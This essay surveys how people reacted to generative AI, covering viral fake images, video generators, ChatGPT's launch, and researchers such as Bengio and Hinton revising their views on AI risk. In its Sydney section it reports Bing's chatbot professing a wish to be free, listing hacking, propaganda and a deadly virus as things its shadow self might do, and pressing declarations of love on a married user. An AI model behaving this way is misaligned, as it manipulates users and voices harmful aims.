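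The model and television personality Chrissy Teigen also believed the coat was real and did not give it a second thought. "No way am I surviving the future of technology," she wrote the next day, in a post quoted by HuffPost UK's *What The Pope Is Going On Here?*. She was joking about a real reaction.

Pictures of Donald Trump being arrested had circulated a week earlier but fooled fewer people, according to a Poynter article. One likely reason is that an arrest would have been on every news site, so a doubtful reader could check, while hardly anybody checks a story about a coat. Herta Herzog had found the same difference between radio listeners in 1938 who tested what they heard and those who did not.

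Unlike Teigen, Pablo Xavier knew the picture was fake, and he was surprised that anyone thought it was real. He had come up with it while on hallucinogenic mushrooms because he thought the Pope would look funny in a funny jacket. Within days, TheWrap's *Creator of Viral Pope Photo in Puffer Jacket Was Tripping on Mushrooms* reported that he now thought nobody should use AI to make pictures of public figures. He also wanted governments to regulate such images, and said in an interview quoted in My Modern Met's *Photo of Pope Francis Wearing a Stylish Puffer Jacket* that he had not thought about their effects before. Like Joseph Weizenbaum, he changed his mind after seeing how other people responded to something he had made.

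People who believed the picture of the coat was real were not shocked until they saw the correction, and those who never saw it did not knowingly encounter generative AI. If generators improve until people stop noticing fakes, more people will see them and fewer will be startled, unless somebody tells them what they have seen.

### Film-makers and video

Tyler Perry, who owns a film studio in Atlanta, had heard for about a year that video generators were coming. OpenAI unveiled Sora, which makes video clips from text, on 15 February 2024. A week later, Perry said he had put an $800 million expansion with 12 more sound stages on hold. In an interview quoted by TheWrap's *Tyler Perry Halts $800 Million Expansion of Atlanta Studio*, he said he had been told about the technology, but "actually seeing the capabilities, it was mind-blowing". He said a director who wanted snow in Colorado or a scene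 on the moon would only have to type it. He feared that many jobs would be lost, and TheGrio's *Tyler Perry puts studio expansion plans on hold* (2024) quotes him as saying, "There's got to be some sort of regulations in order to protect us."

Perry's case is good evidence that a demonstration can move someone to act when a description hasn't, since he had the description for a year and did nothing so drastic. He also changed plans involving a great deal of money, which is stronger evidence than a statement of shock, though he may have had other reasons to hesitate over so large a project. He had already used AI on two productions to avoid hours in ageing make-up, and one reader's comment under TheWrap's article asked why he had not hired make-up artists if he cared so much about jobs. Another reader noticed that a woman's legs swapped sides in a Sora clip of her walking through a city at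 night, whereas Perry concluded from similar clips that he might not need to build sets in the future.

OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025 with an app for sharing clips, and promoted the model as possibly "the GPT-3.5 moment for video". The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. It let people use well-known characters freely, and The Decoder recalled that it "immediately rattled Hollywood". The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, issued a statement on 6 October. By January downloads had fallen by 45%, and in March OpenAI announced that it would close the app (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). The novelty of making clips evidently wore off for many users within months, but download figures can't show whether film-makers had stopped worrying.

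Seedance 2.0, a video generator made by the Chinese company ByteDance, caused fresh alarm in February 2026. On 11 February the film-maker Ruairi Robinson posted a clip that he said had taken a two-line prompt. A Seedance clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise drew 1.7 million views that month. Rhett Reese, who co-wrote *Deadpool*, responded, "I hate to say it. It's likely over". Robinson was less sure, and wrote that the people who said Hollywood was finished might be right, or might be finished too. TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood's Latest AI Boogeyman* compared the uproar with the one over Sora 2 and said such episodes were almost becoming routine.

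The studios' association told ByteDance on 12 February to stop infringing its members' copyright, and sent a cease-and-desist letter on 20 February. Axios noted that the association had never sent one to a major AI firm before. The two sides signed an agreement in August, and PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reported that ByteDance had put protections into its newest generators. One of these, Seedance 2.5, can make 30 seconds of video with sound in one pass, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). The agreement dealt with copying and did nothing obvious for the crews whose jobs worried Perry. The generator they might have to compete with had also improved in the meantime.

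The first AI-made feature film in Chinese cinemas opened on 23 October. Li (2026), in *首部AI电影进院线* ("The first AI film reaches cinemas"), reported that it had taken 1.678 million yuan by 2 November, against a budget in the order of ten million. Even on its best day, the average screening drew 1.2 people. One viewer, Dong Zhihao, went after selling his shares in the studio that day. Some of the images exceeded his expectations, but he left thinking that the stock market's excitement about AI films was mostly hype and that he had been right to sell. If anything, seeing the film made him less impressed by AI.

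*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, in which every image is AI-made, opened in Los Angeles on 4 December. Its director, Zack London, calls the technology a new form of computer-generated imagery and says that about 31 people worked 60-hour weeks on the film for a year. Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) reports that the producer has been telling nervous cinema owners that it is "human-made". The Motion Picture Academy has ruled the film ineligible for the animation Oscar because the Academy's rules define animation as a human craft. The film criticises AI, and the Chinese one is about a super-AI that runs out of control. If someone left either film frightened of AI, it would be hard to tell whether the images or the story had frightened them.

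By December 2026 the argument over convincing video was largely about art. When a surreal short film by a YouTube creator spread on X that month, the posts quoted in *This Specific AI Video Is Tearing Society Apart* (Landymore, 2026) were about whether it meant anything and whose style the software had taken. One person who liked the film still called it "mimicry without substance".

### Judging the same picture differently

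That verdict fits an argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman, 2023). The paper compares people's awe at generative AI with the wonder that greeted earlier breakthroughs in art, when painters did something that had seemed impossible. But it also observes that people tend to define what is human as the opposite of whatever an algorithm does. If so, a person can be astonished by a machine's picture and still believe that humans are distinctive, by deciding that skill with images was never the important part of being human.

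Experiments show that people rate art lower when they think a machine made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, describes one in which 565 participants saw identical paintings labelled as either human-created or AI-generated. They gave the paintings labelled AI-generated lower ratings for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning. The label must therefore have caused the difference, but it is less clear why. People may have been defending human distinctiveness, they may value effort, or they may share Ortiz's view of how companies got their training data.

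The same paper cites 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust even among people who already suspected it. The penalty is also older than the current generators. In earlier research, readers preferred news articles labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as computer-written, although the computer-written articles had scored higher for credibility when readers did not know the source. The shocks of 2022 therefore can't have created this prejudice, though they may have strengthened it. These ratings also measure only what people think of a painting or an article. A person could dislike AI art without fearing AI, or could adore the pictures and still think humanity had lost, as Allen did.

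### Doubting genuine photographs

After seeing the picture of the Pope's coat, many people thought they could no longer trust their eyes, and research has mostly supported them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites work in which people could not tell generated portraits from photographs and rated the generated faces as more trustworthy. It also describes an experiment in which participants judged white AI faces to be human more often than they did real white faces, and those who made the most mistakes were the most confident. Results vary with the material. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reviews one study in which people identified AI artworks with moderate accuracy, and a large study across several countries in which participants often did no better than chance on images, sound and text.

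*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) offers a plausible explanation for the misplaced confidence. People remember the fakes they catch but don't notice the ones they miss. The study used an online test of 20 pictures to measure the gap between people's confidence and their ability.

It is harder to establish whether all this has made people doubt real photographs. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), which has the most striking figures, tested one group on pictures of everyday life and another on more unusual scenes. It then asked participants which way they leaned when they could not decide whether a picture was real. In the everyday group, 70% said they would assume that AI had made it, compared with 89% in the other group. The paper describes this as a crisis of trust.

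People who described themselves as suspicious were still rather trusting in practice. The group shown unusual scenes accepted about 60% of the AI-generated pictures as real, and did better on the genuine photographs. They had also just taken a test full of fakes, which would make anyone more suspicious for a few minutes. Without a comparison from before 2022, or with people who had seen no fakes, we can't tell how much of their suspicion AI had caused.

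A better design would show synthetic pictures to a random group of people and then ask everyone about genuine ones. Work by Farooq and de Vreese comes closer to this. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) reports their finding that exposure to AI-made disinformation images complicated people's judgements of authenticity, particularly when detection tools were applied inconsistently.

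Labels, the usual remedy, can stop people from believing a fake image like the one of the Pope's coat, but they can also lead people to dismiss accurate reports. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of how users respond to labels on images, describes earlier research in which an AI label made people trust headlines less, even true ones, because they assumed that a machine had written the whole article.

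The results described here, for both art and photographs, measure taste, trust in particular content and skill at spotting fakes, not concern about AI in general. The closest is a finding, cited in the paper on video platforms, that 70% of respondents in one study felt AI-generated content would harm their experience of social media, which is a much narrower concern than the belief that AI endangers humanity.

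## ChatGPT and the Bing chatbot, November 2022 to spring 2023

Chatbots raise the question of machine minds more directly than image generators do, because a user can ask a chatbot about itself and get an answer. The technology behind them existed well before most people had heard of it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in June 2020, and both could continue a text in fairly convincing prose.

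Few people outside the field paid attention to GPT-2 or GPT-3. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama et al., 2023) counted English-language tweets about individual AI systems up to 26 March 2023, excluding retweets and accounts that looked like bots. It found about 30,000 tweets about GPT-2, 237,000 about GPT-3 and 1.75 million about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT averaged about 15,000 tweets a day, compared with roughly 230 for GPT-3 and 20 for GPT-2.

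### Why a chat window made the difference

ChatGPT ran on an updated version of GPT-3. The original model continued whatever text it received, so a user who wanted a recipe had to write something that a recipe would follow. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so a user could type a plain request and then ask for changes, and the program would take the earlier messages into account.

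ChatGPT was also much easier to access than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI had restricted access to those, and Davis recalls in Burning Shore that some users reached them through AI Dungeon, a fantasy game that ran on them. On 5 December 2022 the technology writer Ben Thompson suspected that the critical difference was ChatGPT being free and easy to use. People had read samples of GPT-3's output, but now they could produce their own. Thompson compared this with the jump in interest when Midjourney made AI art easy. The blogger John Gruber (2022), who quoted him that day, could manage only "Wow" about ChatGPT, though he felt he ought to have something profound to say.

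Access can't explain everybody's reaction, though. Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the Wharton business school, was astonished even though he had been using OpenAI's models for some time and had assigned his students to use AI in class. In his December 2022 article *ChatGPT Is a Tipping Point for AI*, he explained that earlier versions could technically do the same tasks, but much worse than an average person. The improvement in quality probably mattered most for people like him, while the free website probably mattered most for people who had never used GPT-3. Users also publicized their surprise, posting so many screenshots of their conversations that Miyazaki and colleagues could extract more than 93,000 prompts from them.

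The most quoted adoption figures for ChatGPT are a million users in five days and 100 million monthly users within two months. Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022), in *I think this is the most disruptive technology*, give the five-day figure and compare it with about 75 days for Instagram and 300 for Facebook. It came from OpenAI, which could count its own accounts, although many people open an account and never return. *The politics of AI* gives the 100 million figure without a source. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated it from web traffic, so it is much less certain. Even if the true number were half that, ChatGPT would still have spread extraordinarily fast.

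Journalists reacted quickly to ChatGPT. On 12 December, Meyer and Murray (2022) suggested in Fortune that its arrival might be the most important news event of a year in which Russia had invaded Ukraine.

### What early users posted

Haque and colleagues collected English tweets containing the word "ChatGPT" from 5 to 7 December 2022, and had 10,732 after removing retweets and duplicates. A program sorted these into nine topics according to the words they shared. The researchers tried an automatic sentiment classifier but didn't trust some of its results, so they read 100 random tweets from each topic themselves. Two people labelled each batch as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" included tweets that mixed praise with criticism.

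Tweets about using ChatGPT for entertainment were 92% positive, and those about programming were 81% positive. The other seven topics came out as follows:

| Topic | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its command of language | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| Its intelligence | 78% | 2% | 20% |
| Business | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Careers and opportunities | 75% | 9% | 16% |
| Search engines | 54% | 31% | 15% |
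| Education | 52% | 16% | 32% |
| Testing it with questions | 38% | 40% | 22% |

Most of the worries were practical. Users expected students to hand in essays they had not written, and programmers to lose work. Some disliked how confidently ChatGPT gave wrong answers. A few worried about hacking and terrorism. None of the nine topics was about a threat to humanity, although a few tweets on that subject could have been sorted into them.

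The sample leans towards enthusiasts. Among users whose occupation the researchers could identify, the largest groups were software practitioners, academics and students, and people who tweet about a product in its first week have usually sought it out. The labels run from negative to positive, so they can't distinguish users whose picture of machines has just changed from users who simply enjoyed the output. One user who had played twenty questions with ChatGPT wrote that it "Really felt like an interaction with a new kind of entity". The researchers quote this as an example of enthusiasm, and they were probably right about the user's mood, but it is also as near to ontological shock as anything in the paper.

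Studies of later posts found a similar mood. *ChatGPT* (Leiter, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analysed over 300,000 tweets from the chatbot's first two and a half months and found that joy was the dominant emotion. *ChatGPT in education* (2023) found that Twitter users were mostly positive even about ChatGPT in schools, and that the mood varied after updates from the developers and public comments by people in the industry. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) found positive sentiment overall on Reddit, but more negative than positive comments in several forums devoted to technology and the future. Some of that negativity was not necessarily a sign of fear, because it came from people who thought the systems were overrated and called them "stochastic parrots".

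### Sleepless nights

Mollick gives a fuller account of his reaction in his book *Co-Intelligence*. He describes showing ChatGPT to his undergraduate entrepreneurship class four days after its release, when hardly anyone there had heard of it. By the end of the class, a student had built a working demonstration of a moving picture frame with a code library he had never used. Mollick then typed a paragraph asking ChatGPT to act as a negotiation teacher. He judged that the resulting exercise did 80% of what had taken his team months to build.

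He says this started his sleepless nights, and he thinks everyone who really gets to know AI will have at least three, lying awake wondering what will happen to their job and their children's jobs, and whether the AI is thinking. His students were nervous as well as excited. Some asked whether they should still become radiologists, and one asked if a machine smarter than a human might arrive before graduation.

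In an article of December 2022, Mollick told companies to understand the change and act on it first. He later included disaster among four possible futures because enough serious people worry about it, but Knowledge at Wharton's *Co-Intelligence* reports that he considers an existential threat unlikely. In an interview, Masters of Scale's *Your 'AI crisis' is totally normal but you'll be fine*, he called the crisis unnerving and said that everyone gets through it. His account matches ontological shock, including doubts about what sort of thing he was dealing with, and the experience made him an advocate of using AI more. He wrote the book well after the event, when he was a well-known guide to the technology, so his account of the sleepless nights may be neater than the events were. However, the 2022 article shows that he thought ChatGPT was a very big deal at the time.

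### The "noosemia" proposal

Two engineers at the University of Rome "La Sapienza" have tried to explain experiences like Mollick's. De Santis and Rizzi (2025), in *Noosemia*, coined the word from the Greek for "mind" and "sign". They use it for the attribution of a mind to a generative AI system because of what it says, when there is no face or body to suggest one. The process runs roughly like this:

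1. A user asks something, perhaps in a vague or complicated way.
2. The system gives a fluent reply that fits the context, and may even clear up what the user meant.
3. The user can't work out how a machine produced it.
4. The user is astonished, which the paper calls the "wow effect".
5. The user credits the system with intentions or even an inner life, while still knowing that it is artificial.

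Each further exchange can repeat the process. But after enough mistakes, or just enough use, the surprise can wear off and the user can go back to treating the system as a tool. De Santis and Rizzi call this "a-noosemia".

The paper compares the user to someone watching a conjuror, who is enchanted despite knowing there is a trick. This comparison exposes a weakness in the paper's argument, because people gasp at conjuring tricks without concluding anything about minds. The paper is also inconsistent about the order of events. In one place, shock prompts the user to attribute a mind to the chatbot, and in another, the shock reflects an attribution the user has already made. Anyone designing an experiment would need to know which to measure first.

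The evidence is anecdotal. De Santis recalls his first conversation with ChatGPT, in which it explained how it worked. He also describes a friend in a café who watched a later model identify the bottles in a fridge and infer from a reflection in the glass that the fridge was in a bar. An elderly professor of literature was astonished when ChatGPT composed a nonsense poem in the style of Fosco Maraini. These people were evidently surprised, but De Santis doesn't report asking them whether they thought the machine had a mind. He and Rizzi say they have not tried to measure or test noosemia.

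*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) partially tests the idea that surprise fades, using 137,154 posts made on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between December 2022 and November 2025. Predictions about future AI and discussions of how language models work became much less common. Among requests for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT or seeking guidance fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% at the end of the period, while complaints that it was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. Over time, users seem to have asked less about what ChatGPT was and come to expect it to work.

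But posts about AI sentience became more common from the summer of 2024, and posts about emotional attachment became more common after OpenAI released GPT-4o that May. If noosemia came mainly from first encounters, talk of machine minds should have faded as the novelty wore off. It may depend more on how a model talks and how long people have used it, which would fit the slow "epistemic drift" that Pollak and colleagues worry about. The Reddit data can't settle this, because people post what they think is worth posting, and the researchers left the first month out of their trend analysis.

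Manhaes, Miller and Schroeder (2025) report measurements of disappointment with AI in *The Quasi-Creature and the Uncanny Valley of Agency*. In a three-hour workshop with 37 participants at an art and design university, people who found the AI less efficient were more frustrated with it. The researchers argue that users take an impressive system's mistakes as failures of understanding. But the frustration could have a simpler explanation, since people also get frustrated with slow printers, which they don't expect to understand anything.

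Someone who attributes a mind to a chatbot will not necessarily fear it. De Santis and Rizzi suspect that noosemia has made investors and technologists enthusiastic, perhaps overconfident, and has indirectly contributed to the AI boom. If they are right, the shock speeds up AI development, even though it is supposed to make people want to slow it down.

### Kevin Roose and "Sydney"

The best-known case of a frightening encounter came two and a half months after ChatGPT's release. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft unveiled a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology for its search engine, Bing. The limited group of testers included Kevin Roose, the New York Times columnist who had reported on Jason Allen's prize in Colorado. At first, Roose wrote that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. On the evening of 14 February, he talked to the chatbot for two hours.

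Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, describes the exchange and supplies the transcript. He first asked the chatbot about its name and rules, and it said it felt good about its rules and did not want to change any. He then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds hidden desires, and asked what the chatbot's was like. It said it might not have one. When Roose asked it to try to imagine one and to be "as unfiltered as possible", its reply included "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive".

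When Roose asked what its shadow self might do, the chatbot listed hacking into computers and spreading propaganda. Later it wrote about making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, and a safety filter deleted the message. After about an hour it said that its real name was Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name, and that it was in love with him. Roose replied that he was happily married and had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner, and the chatbot told him the dinner had been boring. He asked for help buying a rake, and it helped him before returning to the subject of love.

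Roose had trouble sleeping. For a few hours he had "a foreboding feeling that A.I. had crossed a threshold", and he described the conversation as his strangest experience with any technology. He wrote that he had thought the biggest problem with these models was factual error, but now worried that they would learn to persuade people to do destructive things, and might eventually carry out dangerous acts of their own. His essay appeared two days after the conversation, so he had little time to forget what he had felt.

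By daylight Roose was sure that Sydney was not conscious and was predicting suitable answers from the text it had learned from. He had tested half a dozen advanced chatbots and knew reasonably well how they worked. The chatbot also compared Matt O'Brien, another technology reporter, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. He told NPR, in GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), that understanding the basics didn't stop him from becoming deeply unsettled. Both men were shaken without forming any lasting belief that the chatbot had a mind. Roose's fears still changed, because he revised his view of what such systems could do to people.

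### How critics and Microsoft explained it

A language model bases each reply on all the text in the conversation, including its own earlier replies. After Roose brought up hidden desires and asked for unfiltered answers, a dark confession was a likely continuation, and each confession made another more likely. The columnist Ezra Klein, whom Davis quotes, explained that people have written many stories about sinister AI and the system predicted that Roose wanted one. Pirate Wires, in ruder terms, pointed out that the chatbot had first denied having human emotions and that Roose had kept pushing.

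This accounts well for the shadow self but less well for the declarations of love, which Roose had not asked for and repeatedly tried to stop. He suggested that the model might have been drawing on novels in which an AI seduces a human. That is plausible, but nobody confirmed it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose he didn't know why it had happened.

The night before Roose's essay appeared, according to GeekWire, Microsoft explained in a post titled *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes copied the tone of the person questioning it. Microsoft also reported that testers had given 71% of the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. Scott called Roose's conversation "part of the learning process" and said that such things would be impossible to discover in a laboratory.

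Both Klein's explanation and Microsoft's make it less likely that Sydney wanted anything. They are less comforting about safety, because Microsoft had released a product whose developers could not predict what it would write in a two-hour conversation and planned to find out from customers. A reader could accept that Sydney was only continuing a story and still be more worried about AI companies than before.

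Microsoft responded on 17 February by limiting users to five exchanges per session and 50 a day. It said that most people found their answers within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Many testers were annoyed, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported a backlash on social media. Within a week Microsoft raised the limits to six exchanges per session and 60 a day, saying it had heard from many users who wanted longer chats back. The people who complained may not have been typical, but they had used the same chatbot as Roose, had presumably heard about his conversation with it, and still wanted fewer restrictions.

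### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Roose had rolled his eyes at Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in June 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine's job included testing LaMDA, so he knew it was a program. He still believed it was sentient, so LaMDA passed the Garland test with him, while Sydney failed it with Roose.

But Lemoine worried mainly about LaMDA itself, and argued that researchers should ask for its consent before experimenting on it. Google rejected his claim that LaMDA was sentient and fired him that July. His beliefs about what exists had changed far more than Roose's, and the change led him to worry about how people treat AI. Roose denied that the chatbot was sentient, and became afraid of what the technology might do to people.

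Hardly anyone outside Google could talk to LaMDA, so people who read about the affair were mostly judging Lemoine. With Bing, other testers could look for Sydney themselves, and several found it. Ben Thompson, who Roose says is not prone to hyperbole, described his own encounter as the most surprising computer experience of his life.

### Two writers who raised the alarm

Erik Hoel, a writer with a doctorate in the neuroscience of consciousness, went further than Roose. In *I am Bing, and I am evil*, he argued that AI had joined nuclear war and climate change as a threat to the whole species. He did not think Sydney was coherent or intelligent enough to do much harm, but he worried about its successors. He argued that humans had probably killed off their nearest rivals, including the Neanderthals, and that companies were now building new rivals for profit. He thought public pressure might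 stop them, since only a few firms could afford to do this. "Right now, you don't need a plan," he wrote. "You just need to panic." He signed a petition to unplug Bing and recommended non-violent protest modelled on that of climate activists.

Sydney supports only part of this argument. Its threats are weak evidence that future systems will behave like a rival species, but better evidence for Hoel's complaint that Microsoft would release an unstable product to show it off. The company's own account of learning from the public tends to support that complaint. Hoel's essay does not describe a conversation of his own with the chatbot. He relied on screenshots, mostly from Reddit, and admitted that he could not verify them and that one or two might be hoaxes. He already knew the standard arguments about superintelligence, and readers had been writing to him about the apocalypse. The essay gives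 no sign that he was unworried before Sydney, which seems to have given him an occasion to write and a title.

Davis gives better evidence of a change, because he says what he thought beforehand. But his alarm started with a printed book, *Pharmako-AI*, and he found ChatGPT, the product that introduced AI to the general public, much harder to provoke than GPT-3, which had frightened him. He expected companies to train chatbots until they were helpful and "kind of boring", while something stranger developed out of sight. He quoted Klein's explanation of Sydney with approval, but it did not calm him, because he took it to mean that nobody could ever fully understand a chatbot by questioning it.

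Other people were struck by Sydney but did not warn about AI. The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023) introduced an interview with Roose by comparing the new systems to the discovery of an alien intelligence, and concluded that AI would be one of the most important stories of the decade. The novelist Mary Gaitskill had found AI eerie and frightening before she read Roose's conversation, so her fear can't be attributed to Sydney.

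### Did the encounter cause the alarm?

Of these accounts, Roose's is the strongest evidence that talking to the chatbot changed someone's view, because he described his views before and after, and only one evening separated them. But he was not a typical user. Technology columnists look for striking experiences with new products as part of their job, and he had deliberately pushed the chatbot to see what it would do. Hoel and Davis were practised essayists who already followed the debate about AI risk, so they knew an argument that could make sense of their unease. Someone who had never heard that argument might have had the same conversation and concluded that Bing was broken.

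Miyazaki and colleagues came closer to testing this on ordinary users, or at least on ordinary Twitter users. They took 3,000 people, 100 from each of 30 occupations, and found the day on which each first tweeted about a generative AI tool. They then examined the tone of tweets with the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence in the 60 days before and after. If *d* is the number of days since that first tweet, their model is:

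- before it, tone = *a* + *b* × *d*;
- after it, tone = *a* + *b* × *d* + *J* + *c* × *d*.

Here *J* is any sudden jump and *c* is any change in the trend. More people tweeted about AI straight after their first mention of a tool, but the researchers found no change in tone. When they analysed the tools separately, they found a significant jump only for Midjourney, where tone became more positive by 0.109 on a scale from −1 to 1. Three occupations also became more positive, including illustrators, who had started unusually low. With 30 occupations, one or two such results would be likely by chance.

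This counts against the idea that a first encounter usually makes people hostile to AI. It is much weaker evidence about fear, because people can write excitedly about a technology that frightens them, and their first tweet about it may not coincide with their first use. Hashtags also attract promoters. After ChatGPT's release, "memecoins" and "binance" were among the five most distinctive words in tweets about AI, and the rise in positive sentiment in early 2023 came mainly from people talking about cryptocurrency.

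Conversations like Roose's were also rare. If only about 1% of Bing chats reached 50 messages, most testers never had a chat long enough for Sydney to appear. Most of the public had no access to Bing's chatbot and read about it instead. The law professor Michael Dorf, for instance, found the transcript deeply disturbing, and used it in *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Hal* (Dorf, 2023) to discuss whether an AI could be sentient. If Sydney changed many people's views of AI risk, it must have done so mostly through the press, the public route that Pollak and colleagues describe.

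By April 2023, Sydney was only one of several news stories that could have frightened readers. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) found that fears about the end of civilisation appeared periodically in press coverage, and linked this language to particular news events.

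## Specialists taken by surprise: AI researchers and professional writers

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal whose research helped make systems like GPT-4 possible, signed the pause letter in March 2023. Specialists like him are a good test of whether shock changes minds. They know how a language model works, so a fluent reply should mislead them less easily than it would a newcomer. Some also said what they expected of AI long before ChatGPT, so we don't depend entirely on their memories of their earlier views. But they have more at stake than a casual user, because a machine that does their work well may threaten their career or make them regret it.

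### Three scientists who changed their minds

Bengio gives the most careful account of such a change in his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He understood the argument but still felt good about his work. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening.

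When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Over the next month or two he became increasingly impressed, and decided that the best systems had largely mastered language. GPT-4 then made obvious progress at deliberate reasoning, although its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power, training and data. Bengio had argued in his papers that such systems lacked some ingredients for reasoning, and had spent over two years on a method that might supply them. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

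Time, which interviewed Bengio later that month, wrote that he had a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT, but in his essay he wrote that his concern "gradually grew" over the winter and spring. He began the essay by correcting a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he had never said. Journalists seem to prefer a sudden shock to a gradual change, as newspapers did in 1938. Bengio acted on his new view. After signing the letter he testified to the US Senate, and he planned to move his research towards making AI safe.

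Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio's mentor and fellow winner of the 2018 Turing Award, described a quicker change. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether AI systems will be more intelligent than us. He had previously worried mainly about autonomous weapons and fake news. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he said he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" and now saw a significant chance that AI would wipe out humanity. He was shocked that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. He had just made up the joke, so the model could not have copied the explanation.

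Explaining a joke is weak evidence that machines will replace us, and Hinton needed a further argument, which Bengio summarises. Computers can copy what one network has learned to another many orders of magnitude faster than people can share what they know, since speech carries only about 39 bits per second. Many machines can therefore learn in parallel and pool the results. If so, a machine that used the same principles as human intelligence would still end up far ahead of us. This argument does not depend on a machine explaining jokes, but PaLM seems to have convinced Hinton that it had become urgent.

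Hinton told Google in March 2023 that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, and in May he began to warn the public. Fortune reported that he had resigned specifically to do this. But Brown, who covered a talk Hinton gave that week, reported that Hinton also mentioned his age, 75, so his resignation is slightly weaker evidence of alarm than the headlines suggested. Later that month he and Bengio were the lead signatories of a statement, quoted by the online publication Obsolete, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

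The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), was the most distressed of the three. He grew up with computers that a single typing error could make fail. He told Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*, a June 2023 podcast episode, that he had expected AI to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. Now part of him expected machines to eclipse humanity in five years, and part of him in twenty. He thought they might destroy us, and that otherwise they would become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He thought about this every day, and it depressed him more than anything had in a very long time.

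Hofstadter had also changed his mind about what machines are, which makes his case the closest of the three to ontological shock. He had long held that symbols have meaning when they consistently track things in the world. The words of recent chatbots seemed to him to do this, so he felt he had to grant that the words had meaning, and then that the chatbots had ideas, thinking, and some degree of consciousness. It amazed him that this could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, because his books had explained the self as a kind of loop. (A chatbot does take each word it produces as input for the next, but this loop is much simpler than the one he had in mind.) He wondered whether the human mind was less mysterious than he had thought, and said the comparison made him feel "extremely inferior".

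This was not Hofstadter's first such encounter. He listed systems that had given him pause over about twenty years, including programs that beat the best players at chess and Go. At a meeting with Google engineers in May 2014, he had already declared himself "terrified", partly because of EMI, a program that composed in the style of Chopin. Many of the faculty at a music school had mistaken its work for real Chopin. But at that time he was mostly afraid that the human qualities he valued would turn out to be a bag of tricks. He was also disturbed by forecasts that machines would soon overtake people, which he strongly doubted then but no longer doubted by 2023.

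Hofstadter was terrified but had few proposals for what to do. When Kim asked what people could learn from the discovery of fire, he suggested caution, then added that we might already have set the forest alight and that he saw no way back. That summer he also warned, in a passage quoted by The Decoder (2023), that treating systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities would undermine the nature of truth. This warning is about trusting inadequate machines, whereas the podcast was mostly about the danger of machines being too capable.

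Bengio told Time that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other. That is some evidence that neither persuaded the other, but they had shared a research tradition for decades and were watching the same products. Bengio, Hinton and Hofstadter had also all accepted beforehand that machines could in principle match human intelligence, and had felt safe because they thought it was a long way off. When the new systems made it seem closer, they already had reasons to be afraid. A scientist who had never accepted those arguments would have less cause to change his or her mind. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, knew as much about neural networks and saw the same systems, but continued to dismiss the idea that AI threatens humanity. Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's former student, was in the room in 2014 and heard his fears at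 length, but remained much less worried than he was.

Bengio tried to explain such disagreements between colleagues by suggesting that researchers want to believe their work does good, so they dismiss the thought that it could contribute to a catastrophe or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He admitted to having done the same, but he also warned that people who have taken strong positions, himself included, should look for biases behind their own certainty. His explanation helps show how an expert could know about a danger for years without reacting to it, but it doesn't show who is right about the danger.

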